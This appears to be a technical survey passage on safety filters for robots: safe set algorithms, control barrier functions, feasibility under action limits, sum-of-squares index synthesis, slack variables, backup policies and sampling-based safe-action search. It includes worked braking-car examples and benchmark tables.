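When the obstacle is a person, φ' also depends on how the person moves. Liu writes the condition as L·u ≤ S. For an arm, the vector L translates motion along the line between the person and the nearest point of the arm into joint accelerations. S combines the margin η with the effects of the arm's momentum and the person's motion. If the dynamics are control-affine, the permitted actions form a half-space, and the nearest permitted action has the same closed form as in the barrier filter.

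The robot can't predict the person's next movement exactly. Liu requires safety for every movement within an uncertainty range, rather than relying on the person to avoid the robot or trusting a single prediction. The safe set algorithm keeps the size of that range constant. A variant, the safe exploration algorithm, estimates the prediction error as it runs and sets the range to cover three standard deviations of that error. Liu compared them in a simulation in which a vehicle crossed the path of a simulated person, whom a human controlled with a trackpad. With the constant range, the vehicle set off at once but later had to slow down, and its speed profile was jagged. With the estimated range, it waited about 50 time steps until its predictions improved, then drove more smoothly. Both versions kept the required distance.

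Liu and Tomizuka tested the algorithm on a simulated six-joint arm that had to hold a resting position while staying at least 0.2 m from a real person tracked by a depth camera. The distance stayed above the limit throughout with the algorithm, but without it fell below the limit between time steps 30 and 110 (0.1 seconds each). The first correction came at step 22, 0.8 seconds before the limit would have been broken, because the index responds to closing speed as well as distance. Each correction took about 4 milliseconds, mostly to find the nearest points on the arm and the person, and less than 1 millisecond in compiled code. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the person. Liu and Tomizuka note that someone can always collide with an arm on a fixed base, especially on purpose, so they recommend keeping mechanical safeguards as well.

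### How the methods compare

Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, put the safe set algorithm, the barrier method and two older methods into one framework. The potential field method adds a push away from the obstacle once φ ≥ 0. The sliding mode algorithm adds a correction in the direction that lowers φ fastest, large enough to make φ fall. Wei and Liu prove that in their simplest forms all four methods change only the part of the action that affects φ. The methods differ in how large the change is and when it begins.

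The framework also explains when each rule interferes more with the robot's task. With a loosely tuned index, the safe set algorithm is more efficient because it rarely intervenes, while the barrier rule can alter actions far from any obstacle. With a cautious index, both intervene often, and the barrier rule is more efficient because most of its corrections are small. Wei and Liu therefore propose the sublevel safe set algorithm, which applies the barrier rule φ' ≤ −λφ only when φ ≥ 0.

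They tested the methods on four simulated robots that pursued goals while a ball imitating a person moved nearby, in 40 scenarios of 30 seconds. Their strictest measure is the number of goals a method reached, on average, with its best collision-free settings:

| Method | Ball | Unicycle | Two-joint arm | Four-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublevel safe set | 7.23 | 3.13 | 0.96 | 5.23 |
| Barrier rule | 6.07 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
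| Safe set | 5.17 | 2.37 | collided | 4.53 |
| Sliding mode | 5.37 | 3.23 | 0.39 | 5.83 |
| Potential field | 2.50 | collided | 0.03 | 4.10 |

The sublevel algorithm was best on two robots and second on the other two. The barrier rule beat the safe set algorithm on the ball and the unicycle, but on the four-joint arm it reached little more than half as many goals. The scores come from simulations in which the person's motion didn't depend on the robot.

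### Many obstacles at once

With several obstacles, the designer can set φ0 to the largest of the values computed for each obstacle, so that it reflects the most dangerous one. Zhao and colleagues do this for mobile robots in the plane. This works when the robot is a single body and the obstacles are far apart. It may not work for a humanoid, because pulling its hand away from one obstacle can push its elbow into another.

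*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) gives every pair of body part and obstacle its own safety index. It models the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with 19 collision spheres. With 50 obstacles there are 950 such pairs, plus 29 pairs of body parts that could hit each other. These constraints can conflict. If a wrist is between two parallel shelves and too close to both, the indices require it to move away from both shelves at once, which no action can do. The robot could still slide the wrist out parallel to the shelves, but the constraints rule that out.

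When constraints conflict in this way, the projected safe set algorithm first finds the smallest total relaxation of the constraints that leaves at least one permitted action, then picks the permitted action nearest to the nominal one. Chen and colleagues compared it with the plain algorithm, which used the nominal action unchanged whenever the constraints conflicted. In eight simulated tasks, the projected version violated the constraints far less. The plain algorithm had conflicting constraints less often in many cases, but only because the simulation let the robot's limbs pass through obstacles into open space, where fewer constraints applied. The projected algorithm also ran on a real G1 while an operator guided its arms into a cabinet. Because relaxing a constraint means violating it, the method reduces collisions but does not guarantee that none occur.

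### Humanoids and arms since 2025

Sun and colleagues compared all five methods on a simulated G1, tuning each method for each task. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 200 steps without a collision. With 50 moving obstacles and the whole body in motion, the barrier and sublevel rules each succeeded in 85% of runs and the safe set algorithm in 78%. In the denser setting of the fixed-base task, where the robot's arms reached among moving obstacles, the safe set algorithm succeeded in 82% of runs, the sublevel rule in 80% and the barrier rule in 48%. Sliding mode succeeded in 95% of runs in that setting but in 47% in the whole-body task.

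Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, reran one of these tasks and varied the number of obstacles. They counted the time steps in which the robot overlapped an obstacle:

| Method | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier rule | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set | 166 | 314 | 294 |
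| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |

Collisions occurred with the safe set algorithm even with five obstacles. Some runs also printed repeated messages that the solver had found no solution. Ghosh and colleagues tested only one task with few random seeds, and the collision counts don't rise steadily with the number of obstacles, so the ranking is tentative. The results do show that these filters lose their safety guarantee in crowded environments.

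The robot model may also contribute. Sun and colleagues treat joint velocities as the actions, so d_min − d has relative degree one and the index needs no speed term. This model assumes that the motors reach any commanded velocity instantly. Real motors have limited torque, and Sun and colleagues list the resulting delay as a threat to safety. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses the gap between a velocity model and the full dynamics with a barrier filter that allows for model error. The filter computes the action 2,000 times a second on TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints, including while an operator steers the robot around obstacles.

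Industrial arms now use barrier constraints in the setting Liu and Tomizuka had in mind. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds limits from the safety standard for industrial robots into the controller of an arm that moves parts near a person. One version keeps the arm inside a narrow tube around its planned path and can slow it along that path. On the real arm, its average tracking error was 1.1 cm, compared with 2.3 cm for a version that could only swerve. The solver missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes.

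## Making sure a safe action always exists

The invariance proofs for barrier functions and safety indices depend on feasibility, the assumption that the controller always finds an action that satisfies the inequality. The humanoid filters that ran out of permitted actions in crowded scenes violated this assumption.

### How action limits empty the safe action set

When actions are unbounded, a single constraint rarely rules out every action. For control-affine dynamics, the condition a·u + b ≥ 0 permits a half-space of actions, which can be empty only if a is zero. But actuator limits confine the actions to a box, which the half-space may not intersect. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) gives an example in which a single state variable x obeys ẋ = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, and the safe set is x ≤ 2. At x = 2, x grows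 at a rate of at least 1 whatever u is. From any state above 1, x eventually exceeds 2, because x + u is positive for every available u. The largest part of the safe set in which a controller can keep the state is x ≤ 1.

The braking car can have no permitted action even when it could still stop in time. Suppose the safety index is φ = 0.5 − d + kv with k = 0.5. Its rate of change is φ' = v + 0.5u, which is v − 1 under full braking, so above 1 m/s no action makes φ fall. At d = 1.5 m and v = 2 m/s, φ is zero and the safe action set is empty. Full braking would still stop the car exactly at the half-metre line, although φ would rise to 0.25 on the way. With k = 0.3, the index also allows states from which the car cannot stop before the line. For example, φ is zero at d = 1.1 m and v = 2 m/s, but even with full braking the car would cross the line at about 1.3 m/s.

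Checking one state is easy. If each component of the action has its own lower and upper limit, the lowest reachable φ' comes from setting each component to the limit that gives the lower φ'. But the state varies continuously, so the requirement covers infinitely many states. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for the car and 10²⁰ for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Even checking every grid point proves nothing about the states in between without a bound on how quickly φ' changes with the state.

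### A rule from the worst case

For a mobile robot in the plane, the infinitely many states reduce to a single worst one. In their work on the implicit safe set algorithm, Zhao and colleagues derive the reduction for the collision-avoidance index

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·d'.

Let θ be the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the obstacle, v its speed relative to the obstacle, a its acceleration and w the rate at which θ changes. Then

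d' = −v cos θ, d'' = −a cos θ + v w sin θ.

The index does not rise if φ' = −n·d^(n−1)·d' − k·d'' ≤ 0. When the robot stands still or moves away from the obstacle, a = w = 0 satisfies this. When it approaches, dividing by k·v·cos θ turns the condition into

−a/v + w tan θ ≥ n·d^(n−1)/k.

The robot can choose a and w to make the left side as large as possible. It brakes at a_min, which is negative, and turns in whichever direction makes w tan θ positive. Turning is useless when θ = 0, and the braking term −a_min/v is smallest at top speed. On the right side, the distance should be as large as possible for the worst case (with n ≥ 1). The condition applies only where φ ≥ 0, which means d^n ≤ σ + d_min^n + k·v cos θ, and this bound is also largest at θ = 0 and v = v_max. So all the worst cases coincide in one state, where the robot heads straight at the obstacle at top speed with φ = 0. Substituting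 that state gives the design rule:

n(σ + d_min^n + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min/v_max.

For the braking car, the right side is 2/2 = 1. With n = 1 the exponent is zero and the left side is 1/k, so k must be at least 1. With n = 2 and σ = 0 the rule becomes 2√(0.25 + 2k) ≤ k, which requires k ≥ 8.12.

| Index | Smallest valid k | Distance at which a car at 2 m/s reaches φ = 0 (m) | Speed limit at d = 1 m (m/s) |
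|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| n = 2 | 8.12 | 4.06 | 0.09 |
| Exact stopping distance | – | 1.50 | 1.41 |

Both indices are safe but cautious. With n = 1, the car needs its full braking power only at top speed and brakes more gently as it slows, so it takes more room to stop. With n = 2, the index is even more cautious, because it lets the speed grow with the square of the distance, whereas the highest speed from which the car can still stop grows with the square root of the spare distance.

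The rule assumes that the robot can produce every combination of a and w within its limits, that at most one obstacle at a time has φ ≥ 0, and that the time between actions is negligible. Longer time steps need a stricter rule.

Zhao and colleagues also tested for safe actions in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks for safe reinforcement learning. They picked an unsafe state at random and computed the change in φ for every combination of the robot's moving and turning commands. Under the plain distance index σ + d_min − d, every command raised φ, so none was safe. Under the index with n = 2 and a velocity term, some commands were safe, and their share grew with k. But on a task with four hazards, the average return fell as k increased, because a larger k makes the robot stay farther from hazards. The best k is therefore the smallest one that leaves a safe action at every state.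 The heat maps of φ's change cover only one state, so they illustrate the rule, but the proof is needed to establish it.

### Sum-of-squares synthesis

The worst-case argument depends on the simple geometry of a robot in the plane. For arms and other machines, an algebraic method can instead search for a k along with a proof that no bad state exists. A bad state is one within the state limits where φ = 0 and no available action makes φ fall. These states form the *refute set*, and an index is valid if its refute set is empty.

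For the car with n = 1, the best action is u = −2, so a bad state must satisfy

v − 2k ≥ 0, 2 − v ≥ 0, φ = 0.

Try k = 1.1. Multiplying both inequalities by 5 and adding them gives

5(v − 2.2) + 5(2 − v) = −1.

At a bad state, neither term on the left could be negative, so they could not add up to −1. Finding the two multipliers therefore proves that no bad state exists.

A theorem of algebraic geometry, the Positivstellensatz, guarantees that a contradiction of this kind exists whenever a set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities is empty. In general, the proof takes the form

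p₀ + p₁γ₁ + p₂γ₂ + … + p₁₂γ₁γ₂ + … + qζ + 1 = 0,

where each γ is a quantity that a bad state makes nonnegative and ζ is one that it makes zero. The multiplier q can be any polynomial. The p's must be sums of squares, such as (x − y)² + 1, so that they can never be negative. At a bad state the left side would be at least 1, which contradicts the equation.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, turn the search for such a proof into a problem for standard software:

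1. They split the refute set by sign. Whether the best action sets a component to its lower or upper limit depends on the sign of that component's coefficient in φ'. With m action components there are up to 2^m sign cases, and each needs its own proof.
2. They replace sines and cosines with new variables. For a joint angle β, x₁ = sin β and x₂ = cos β, with the added equation x₁² + x₂² = 1, so that everything is polynomial.
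3. They restrict all multipliers except p₀ to constants. The equation then fixes p₀, whose coefficients depend on k and those constants.
4. They write p₀ as YᵀQY, where Y lists products of the variables and Q is a symmetric matrix. If the determinants of all the upper-left blocks of Q are positive, p₀ is a sum of squares.

The remaining problem is a nonlinear program for finding one k, and a set of constants for each sign case, that make all these determinants positive. Because of the third step, a failed search doesn't prove that no valid index exists.

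The researchers tested the method on simulated planar arms that had to keep their tip away from a wall. For each solution, a controller pushed the arm toward the wall for 2,000 steps from random starting positions while the safe set algorithm corrected the controller's actions.

| Joints | Solver runs that found an index | Valid indices among those found | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 100% | 0.16 |
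| 4 | 95.6% | 100% | 0.18 |
| 6 | 92.2% | 100% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 91.6% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 14 | 34.7% | 100% | 0.42 |

Every index the solver found was valid, but with 14 joints it found one in only about a third of its runs. The arms were also a favourable case because Zhao and colleagues could treat the joints as independent, so the number of sets of inequalities grew by one with each joint instead of doubling. A general robot with 12 action components would have up to 4,096 sign cases, and a humanoid with 29 joints more than 500 million. For a unicycle, a vehicle model that accelerates along its heading and turns, the smallest k across 1,000 runs was 1.0001, barely above the lower limit of 1 set by the worst-case rule.

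### Action limits that depend on the state

Control limits can change from state to state. A four-legged robot can accelerate from a standstill but not at top speed, and a designer who models it as a unicycle has to account for this. Chen, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space*, make the limits functions of the state and build a refute set from them. They also require φ' < −η at every state with φ ≥ 0, which brings a system back to the region in finite time after a disturbance pushes it out. The condition in the arm experiments applied only where φ = 0, so it keeps a system in the region but doesn't return one that has left.

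For a unicycle with speeds between −1 and 1 m/s, the solver took about 25 seconds and returned k = 0.01. k is this small because the limits let the vehicle reach any permitted speed within one 0.01-second time step, an acceleration of up to 200 m/s². In simulated navigation from random starting points, the vehicle always reached the region and never violated the distance limit afterwards.

No action satisfies the strict condition in one kind of state, where the unicycle stands still inside the forbidden radius with the obstacle exactly to its side. There, φ' = (v + ka) cos θ − kvw sin θ is zero for every action, so φ cannot start to fall at once. Random starting points are almost never in this state, so the simulations would not have revealed the problem. The design rule for the plane avoids this by setting η to zero, which requires only that φ does not rise. The computation also grows exponentially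 with both the number of action components and the number of inequalities that describe the state limits.

### Tightening the region in stages

Another approach starts from a barrier function that fails under the action limits and removes the problem states step by step. Agrawal and Panagou set b₀ = h and define

b₁(x) = the smallest value of ḣ + α₀(h) over all available actions.

If b₁ ≥ 0, even the worst available action satisfies the barrier condition for h. A controller that keeps b₁ nonnegative therefore keeps h nonnegative too. If no controller can do that within the limits, the designer builds b₂ from b₁ in the same way, and so on. The final function b_N is an input-constrained control barrier function if, at every state where all the b's are nonnegative, some available action satisfies the barrier condition for b_N.

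In the example with ẋ = x + u and h = 2 − x, take α₀(h) = ch. The worst action is u = 1, so b₁ = −x − 1 + c(2 − x), which is nonnegative when x ≤ (2c − 1)/(c + 1). With c = 1 this gives x ≤ 0.5, a valid but conservative region. With c = 2 it gives x ≤ 1, the largest region in which any controller can keep the system. With c = 3 it gives x ≤ 1.25, which includes states from which no controller can keep the system safe, so the designer needs another stage or a smaller c.

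Agrawal and Panagou tested the idea on a car following another that moves at constant speed. The following car can brake at no more than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity and must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind. They compared their controller with the barrier program that Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced in 2014, clipping that program's output to the braking limit. The older controller began to brake at 5.0 seconds, reached the braking limit at 5.9 seconds and then left the safe set. The new one began to brake at 2.9 seconds and kept the required distance. Agrawal and Panagou chose the three α functions by hand and confirmed the result by numerically minimizing the final condition over the region. That minimization is generally nonconvex, so a solver that stops at a local minimum could miss a state that violates the condition.

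### Learning the index and the policy together

All these methods use equations of motion or known limits on the motion. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, adjust σ, n and k from experience while the policy is still learning. If s is a state and s' the next one, the condition on an action is φ(s') < max(φ(s) − η, 0). The index parameters minimize the average amount by which the policy fails it:

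J = E[max(0, φ(s') − max(φ(s) − η, 0))].

With a feasible index and a policy that respects it, J is zero.

The policy maximizes reward minus a penalty for failing the condition, and a neural network sets the weight of this penalty for each state. In states with no safe action, no policy can meet the condition, and the ideal weight grows without limit. The weight in these states rises to a cap set by the algorithm, so they dominate the objective, and the index parameters then change to eliminate them. To keep training stable, the algorithm updates the policy most often, the weights less often and the index least often.

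Ma and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym with obstacles of different sizes. Using the plain distance as the index gave the worst safety record, as expected if many states have no safe action. An index with hand-picked parameters still allowed violations around the larger obstacles. Only the learned index produced policies without violations in every environment. Three standard algorithms that constrain average cost produced policies with violations in every environment, even with a cost limit of zero. The learned index reduced reward negligibly when the robot had to push a box but noticeably when it had to reach a goal.

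The method offers less certainty than a sum-of-squares proof because its convergence theorem guarantees only a local optimum and J averages only over states the agent has visited. An index can therefore have zero measured loss and still leave the agent without a safe action in a state it never reached. Neural barrier functions have the same problem, with thousands of parameters instead of three.

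### Several constraints at once

Each constraint can be feasible alone while no action satisfies all of them. Suppose the braking car has a second wall behind it, 1.2 m from the first, and must stay 0.5 m from both. That leaves it 0.2 m of play. With n = 1, k = 1 and σ = 0, the two indices are φ_front = 0.5 − d + v and φ_rear = 0.5 − (1.2 − d) − v, and the barrier rule φ' ≤ −φ bounds the acceleration from both sides:

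d − 0.7 − 2v ≤ u ≤ d − 0.5 − 2v.

The window is always 0.2 m/s² wide, so the two rules are compatible. Tightening each rule by a margin r to absorb model error shrinks the window to 0.2 − 2r, so no action satisfies both when r is above 0.1. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) contains the general result that a single valid constraint of the kind it studies stays feasible after its robustness term is added, but a compatible pair may not.

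Compatibility is easier to prove when actions have no limits. If the constraints' a vectors are linearly independent, some action satisfies them all, and a proof in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also covers pairs of lower and upper limits on the same quantity. But the number of linearly independent vectors cannot exceed the number of action components, and the humanoid that Chen and colleagues modelled has 29 joints and faced more than 200 constraints in their cluttered tasks.

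Chen and colleagues describe several causes of conflict. Sometimes no escape exists, for example when an obstacle moves toward a humanoid already hemmed in by others. In other cases an escape exists but the indices rule it out, as with the wrist between two shelves. In early 2025, Chen and colleagues knew of no method that could design compatible indices on this scale. One earlier method that handled several constraints took more than 1,000 seconds for two constraints on a system with four state variables.

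A controller can also check for conflicts as it runs. In *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the controller computes at each step how far the current constraints are from becoming incompatible under the action limits. It predicts this margin one step ahead for a few candidate accelerations and uses the predictions to choose the command it passes to the filter. This steers the robot away from upcoming conflicts, but a one-step prediction can't rule out a conflict several steps later.

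### Slack variables

When a filter might have no solution, engineers often add a slack variable δ, which relaxes the constraint at a price:

minimize ‖u − u_r‖² + λδ² subject to a·u + b + δ ≥ 0.

The program now always has a solution, because a large enough slack δ satisfies any constraint. But the invariance proof no longer applies, since it needs δ = 0. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) makes the same point about programs that relax both safety and stability, where slack guarantees that a solution exists but not that it is safe.

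With a squared penalty, the filter gives up some safety even where a safe action exists. Suppose the car is on the edge of its largest control-invariant set, at d = 1.5 m and v = 2 m/s, where only full braking is safe, and the policy proposes u = 1. The relaxed program returns u = (1 − 2λ)/(1 + λ), so the car brakes at 1.73 m/s² with λ = 10 and 1.97 m/s² with λ = 100, instead of the required 2 m/s². In both cases, even full braking afterwards can't keep the car out of the forbidden half metre in front of the wall.

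The projected safe set algorithm avoids this trade-off by minimizing the relaxation before it accounts for the proposed action, so the relaxation is zero whenever a safe action exists. Chen and colleagues also built a version that uses weighted slack in a single program, but its weights needed tuning.

The effect of slack depends on which constraint it relaxes as well as on its size. In the cruise-control program of Ames, Xu and colleagues, the slack relaxes the constraint that drives the car toward the desired speed, but not the barrier constraint. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that if such a program has a solution, the system stays safe but may not reach its target. *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) relaxes the barrier constraint, but multiplies the slack by h so that the relaxation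 vanishes at the edge of the region, where Nagumo's condition has to hold. The program can then fail to have a solution only at that edge, and a separate condition on h rules this out.

Small slack in experiments is evidence only about the states tested. *V-OCBF* (2025) learns a barrier function from recorded data and takes the action limits into account. The slack δ stayed close to zero throughout its experiments, which suggests that the learned function is nearly feasible at the states the system visited.

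### Backup policies

A designer can avoid searching for a feasible barrier function by building one from an evasive manoeuvre. This requires a small base set, in which a simple controller can hold the system forever, and a backup policy that performs the manoeuvre and steers the system toward that set. The protected region consists of all states from which the backup policy reaches the base set within a time T without leaving the safe set. It is control-invariant because following the backup policy keeps the system inside it.

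For the car, the base set can be the states at rest at least 0.5 m from the wall, with full braking as the backup. With T = 1 second, the region contains every state with d ≥ 0.5 + v²/4, which is the largest possible set. With T = 0.5 seconds, it contains only speeds up to 1 m/s, since a faster car can't stop within that time. A gentler backup that brakes at 1 m/s² needs T = 2 seconds and gives the smaller region d ≥ 0.5 + v²/2.

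To filter an action, the controller simulates the backup policy from the current state and computes how a small change in that state would alter the safety margin at each moment of the simulated path. Each moment gives one barrier inequality that is linear in the action. The backup policy's own action satisfies all of them, so the safe action set is never empty inside the region, even with several safety constraints. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) compared the resulting regions with those from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and sum-of-squares methods. With a good backup policy, the region came close to the largest control-invariant set in many practical problems.

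The difficulty is then finding the backup policy and the base set, which *Braking within Barriers* (2025) calls the main challenge of the method and addresses for braking vehicles. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out another drawback in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, which is that these filters often evaluate an action by whether the backup manoeuvre remains possible, even when the nominal policy would have stayed safe by itself.

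PS2-RL, which Yun and colleagues presented in June 2026, learns the backup policy. An engineer first uses a linear controller to certify a small base set around an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to reach that set. The value is β^N, with β below 1, for arriving safely after N steps and zero for failing, so quicker arrivals score higher. This policy needs no certificate, because the filter counts a state as safe only if the simulated backup succeeds from it. A poor policy therefore shrinks the protected region but doesn't break the guarantee. In a second phase, the task policy trains with the filter as its last layer.

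The harder of the two test tasks was a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables that had to fly a vertical loop reaching 3.5 m under a ceiling at 3 m. Perfect tracking was therefore impossible. Each method ran with 10 random seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed:

| Method | Position error (m) | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.59 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 1.34 | 100% |
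| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 | 100% |
| High-order barrier function | 3.71 | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| Lagrangian method | 1.94 | 58.6% |

Model predictive shielding also relies on a backup policy, but switches to it entirely when the proposed action fails the check. The high-order barrier function performed poorly because its condition could use only thrust to stay below the ceiling. The quadrotor's rotation affects height only through a higher derivative, so the filter couldn't tilt the craft to avoid the ceiling. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the task-relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%.

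Adding two side walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312. All episodes remained safe, the position error was 0.74 m, and each decision took 0.82 milliseconds instead of 0.62. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, no episode was safe. Adding it only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41–45% worse.

The easier task required a unicycle to keep to a lane. In a separate test of this task with a longer horizon, the protected region covered 98% of the largest control-invariant set on the cross-section examined.

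The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are known and control-affine, that the system starts inside the protected region, and that the control rate is fast enough. The first assumption is the most restrictive for reinforcement learning, where often only a simulator is available.

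## Finding a safe action with only a simulator

A safety filter based on a quadratic program needs the barrier condition in the form a·u + b ≥ 0, where u is the action and a and b come from the equations of motion. A physics simulator returns the next state for a given state and action but doesn't provide these equations, so the solver has no inequality to work with. If the dynamics are not control-affine, the permitted actions may also not form a half-space, since their set can have a curved boundary or consist of separate pieces.

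In 2021, Zhao, He and Liu, in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the implicit safe set algorithm, which needs only a function f that returns the next state. This function can be a simulator or a neural network trained to predict motion. "Model-free" in the title means that the algorithm works without a formula. In reinforcement learning the term usually means that the agent has no model at all, whereas this algorithm queries one many times per decision. To judge an action u in state x, it computes the next state and checks whether

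φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max(φ(x) − η, 0).

With η = 0, an action passes if φ doesn't rise or if φ ends at or below zero. The algorithm searches for a replacement only if the policy's proposed action fails.

### The boundary search

The permitted action nearest to an unsafe proposal lies on the boundary of the safe action set, because from any action inside the set one can move slightly closer to the proposal and still be safe. The search procedure, AdamBA (adaptive momentum boundary approximation), therefore looks for boundary points:

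1. It draws n random directions in the action space, all starting at the proposal.
2. Along each direction, it takes a step of length β and simulates the action it reaches. As long as the action is unsafe, it doubles the step and continues. If it leaves the range of available actions, it drops the direction.
3. When a step lands on a safe action, the boundary lies somewhere in that last step. The procedure tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the safety status changes, and repeats until the interval is shorter than a tolerance ε. It returns the safe end.

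Suppose the braking car can also steer, and the wall is now a round obstacle. The action has two components, the acceleration a, between −2 and 2 m/s², and the rate w at which the angle θ between the car's heading and the obstacle changes, between −2 and 2 rad/s. The car drives at 1 m/s with θ = 30°, 1.37 m from the obstacle. For the index with n = 1, k = 1 and σ = 0, this state has φ = 0. With a very short time step, an action is safe if a ≤ 0.577w − 1, but the search has no access to this formula. The policy proposes a = 1 and w = 0. With β = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, four directions give these results:

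| Direction (a, w) | Simulated trial actions | Boundary point | Size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), braking | (0.7, 0), (0.1, 0), (−1.1, 0) | (−1.01, 0) | 2.01 |
| (−0.6, 0.8), braking and turning away | (0.82, 0.24), (0.46, 0.72), (−0.26, 1.68) | (−0.13, 1.51) | 1.88 |
| (1, 0), accelerating | (1.3, 0), (1.9, 0) | none, next step out of range | – |
| (0, −1), turning toward the obstacle | (1, −0.3), (1, −0.9) | none, next step out of range | – |

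The search takes three outward steps and seven bisections along each of the two successful directions, and uses 24 simulations in total. The algorithm picks the smallest correction it found, which combines braking with a turn. The best possible action is (−0.5, 0.87), with a correction of 1.73, and sampling more random directions would get closer to it.

Doubling the step each time reduces the number of simulations but can overshoot the safe actions. With β = 0.25, the search in the braking direction would try a = 0.75, 0.25 and −0.75, and then −2.75, which is out of range. The procedure would drop this direction even though every acceleration between −2 and −1 is safe.

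### The fallback when no direction succeeds

The full algorithm has two phases. The first runs the boundary search from the proposed action and returns the nearest boundary point. If no direction reaches a safe action, the second phase simulates a grid of actions across the whole range and refines the grid until it finds a safe one, called the anchor.

The anchor may be far from the proposal, so the algorithm then searches along the line between them for a closer safe action. It starts from the proposal with a step of a quarter of the distance, then doubles the step, which tests the points a quarter and three quarters of the way to the anchor. If neither is safe, it starts again from the anchor and steps a quarter of the way back toward the proposal. This returns it to the three-quarter point, which has already tested unsafe, so a boundary must lie between that point and the anchor, and bisection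 finds it. Once the algorithm has an anchor, it always returns a safe action, although not necessarily the nearest one.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem states that a robot that starts with φ ≤ 0 and outside every obstacle's minimum distance stays there. It assumes that:

- the robot and the obstacles are circles moving in a plane, with a relative speed of at most v_max
- the relative acceleration a and the turning rate w have fixed limits on either side of zero, and the robot has a command for every combination of the two
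- the time between actions is negligible
- at most one obstacle at a time has φ ≥ 0
- the dynamics are deterministic, and f reproduces them exactly
- the index satisfies the worst-case design rule for robots in the plane, with η = 0.

Zhao and colleagues describe the assumptions about motion, timing and obstacles as easy to meet in practice. This is less clear for the turning rate, which includes the change in θ as the robot drives past the obstacle. A robot passing 0.5 m to the side of an obstacle at 2 m/s sees θ change at 4 rad/s without steering. To get w = 0, it would have to turn toward the obstacle at 4 rad/s. The violation is harmless here because driving straight past an obstacle makes the distance between them shrink more slowly or grow faster, which lowers φ. But the fixed limits are an idealization. The assumption of a single critical obstacle is more serious, since two obstacles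 may require conflicting actions.

The experiments met the assumption of an exact simulator because the robots were simulated in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, and the filter queried the same simulator. A physical robot differs from its simulator, and the theorem doesn't cover that error. A follow-up, *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022), keeps the search but replaces the simulator with a learned model that estimates its own error. The 2024 version of the algorithm drops the assumption of negligible time steps and adds a rule, the convergence trigger, that helps a robot return to the safe region.

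### When the safe action set is too thin to find

The proof first uses the design rule to show that every state has a safe action, and then shows that the algorithm finds one. The second part relies on a lemma that a nonempty safe action set contains a small hypercube (an interval for one action component, a square for two), though this isn't true of nonempty sets in general. If the set does contain a hypercube, a fine enough grid must have a point inside it.

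The braking car at full speed is a case where a search can miss the only safe action. With n = 1, k = 1 and σ = 0, the index reaches zero at d = 2.5 m when v = 2 m/s, and the design rule holds with equality. At that point φ' = 2 + u, so with a vanishing time step the only safe action is u = −2. A grid that includes the ends of the range tests this value, but a grid of cell midpoints misses it however fine the grid is, and random sampling almost certainly misses it too. From a proposal of u = 1, the doubling steps reach −2 exactly only for special values of β, such as 1 or 3/7.

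Zhao and colleagues partly acknowledge the gap. In their discussion of related work, they limit the guarantee to cases where the safe set is not "a collection of singleton points", but they omit this condition from the theorem's assumptions. The condition is also too weak. If the steering car heads straight at an obstacle at full speed, turning has no immediate effect on φ, so the safe actions are a = −2 with any w. These actions form a line segment, which meets the condition but contains no square.

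A slightly larger k closes the gap. At full speed on the edge of the region, the safe accelerations are those from −2 to −2/k:

| k | Safe accelerations (m/s²) | Evenly spaced values that guarantee a hit | Speed limit at d = 1 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 only | no number is enough | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | −2 to −1.98 | 202 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | −2 to −1.82 | 22 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | −2 to −1.33 | 6 | 0.33 |
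| 2 | −2 to −1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Raising k from 1 to 1.1 slows the car only a little and makes the search finite. This conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' advice to choose the smallest k that leaves a safe action in every state, because the set of safe actions can be thinnest at that value.

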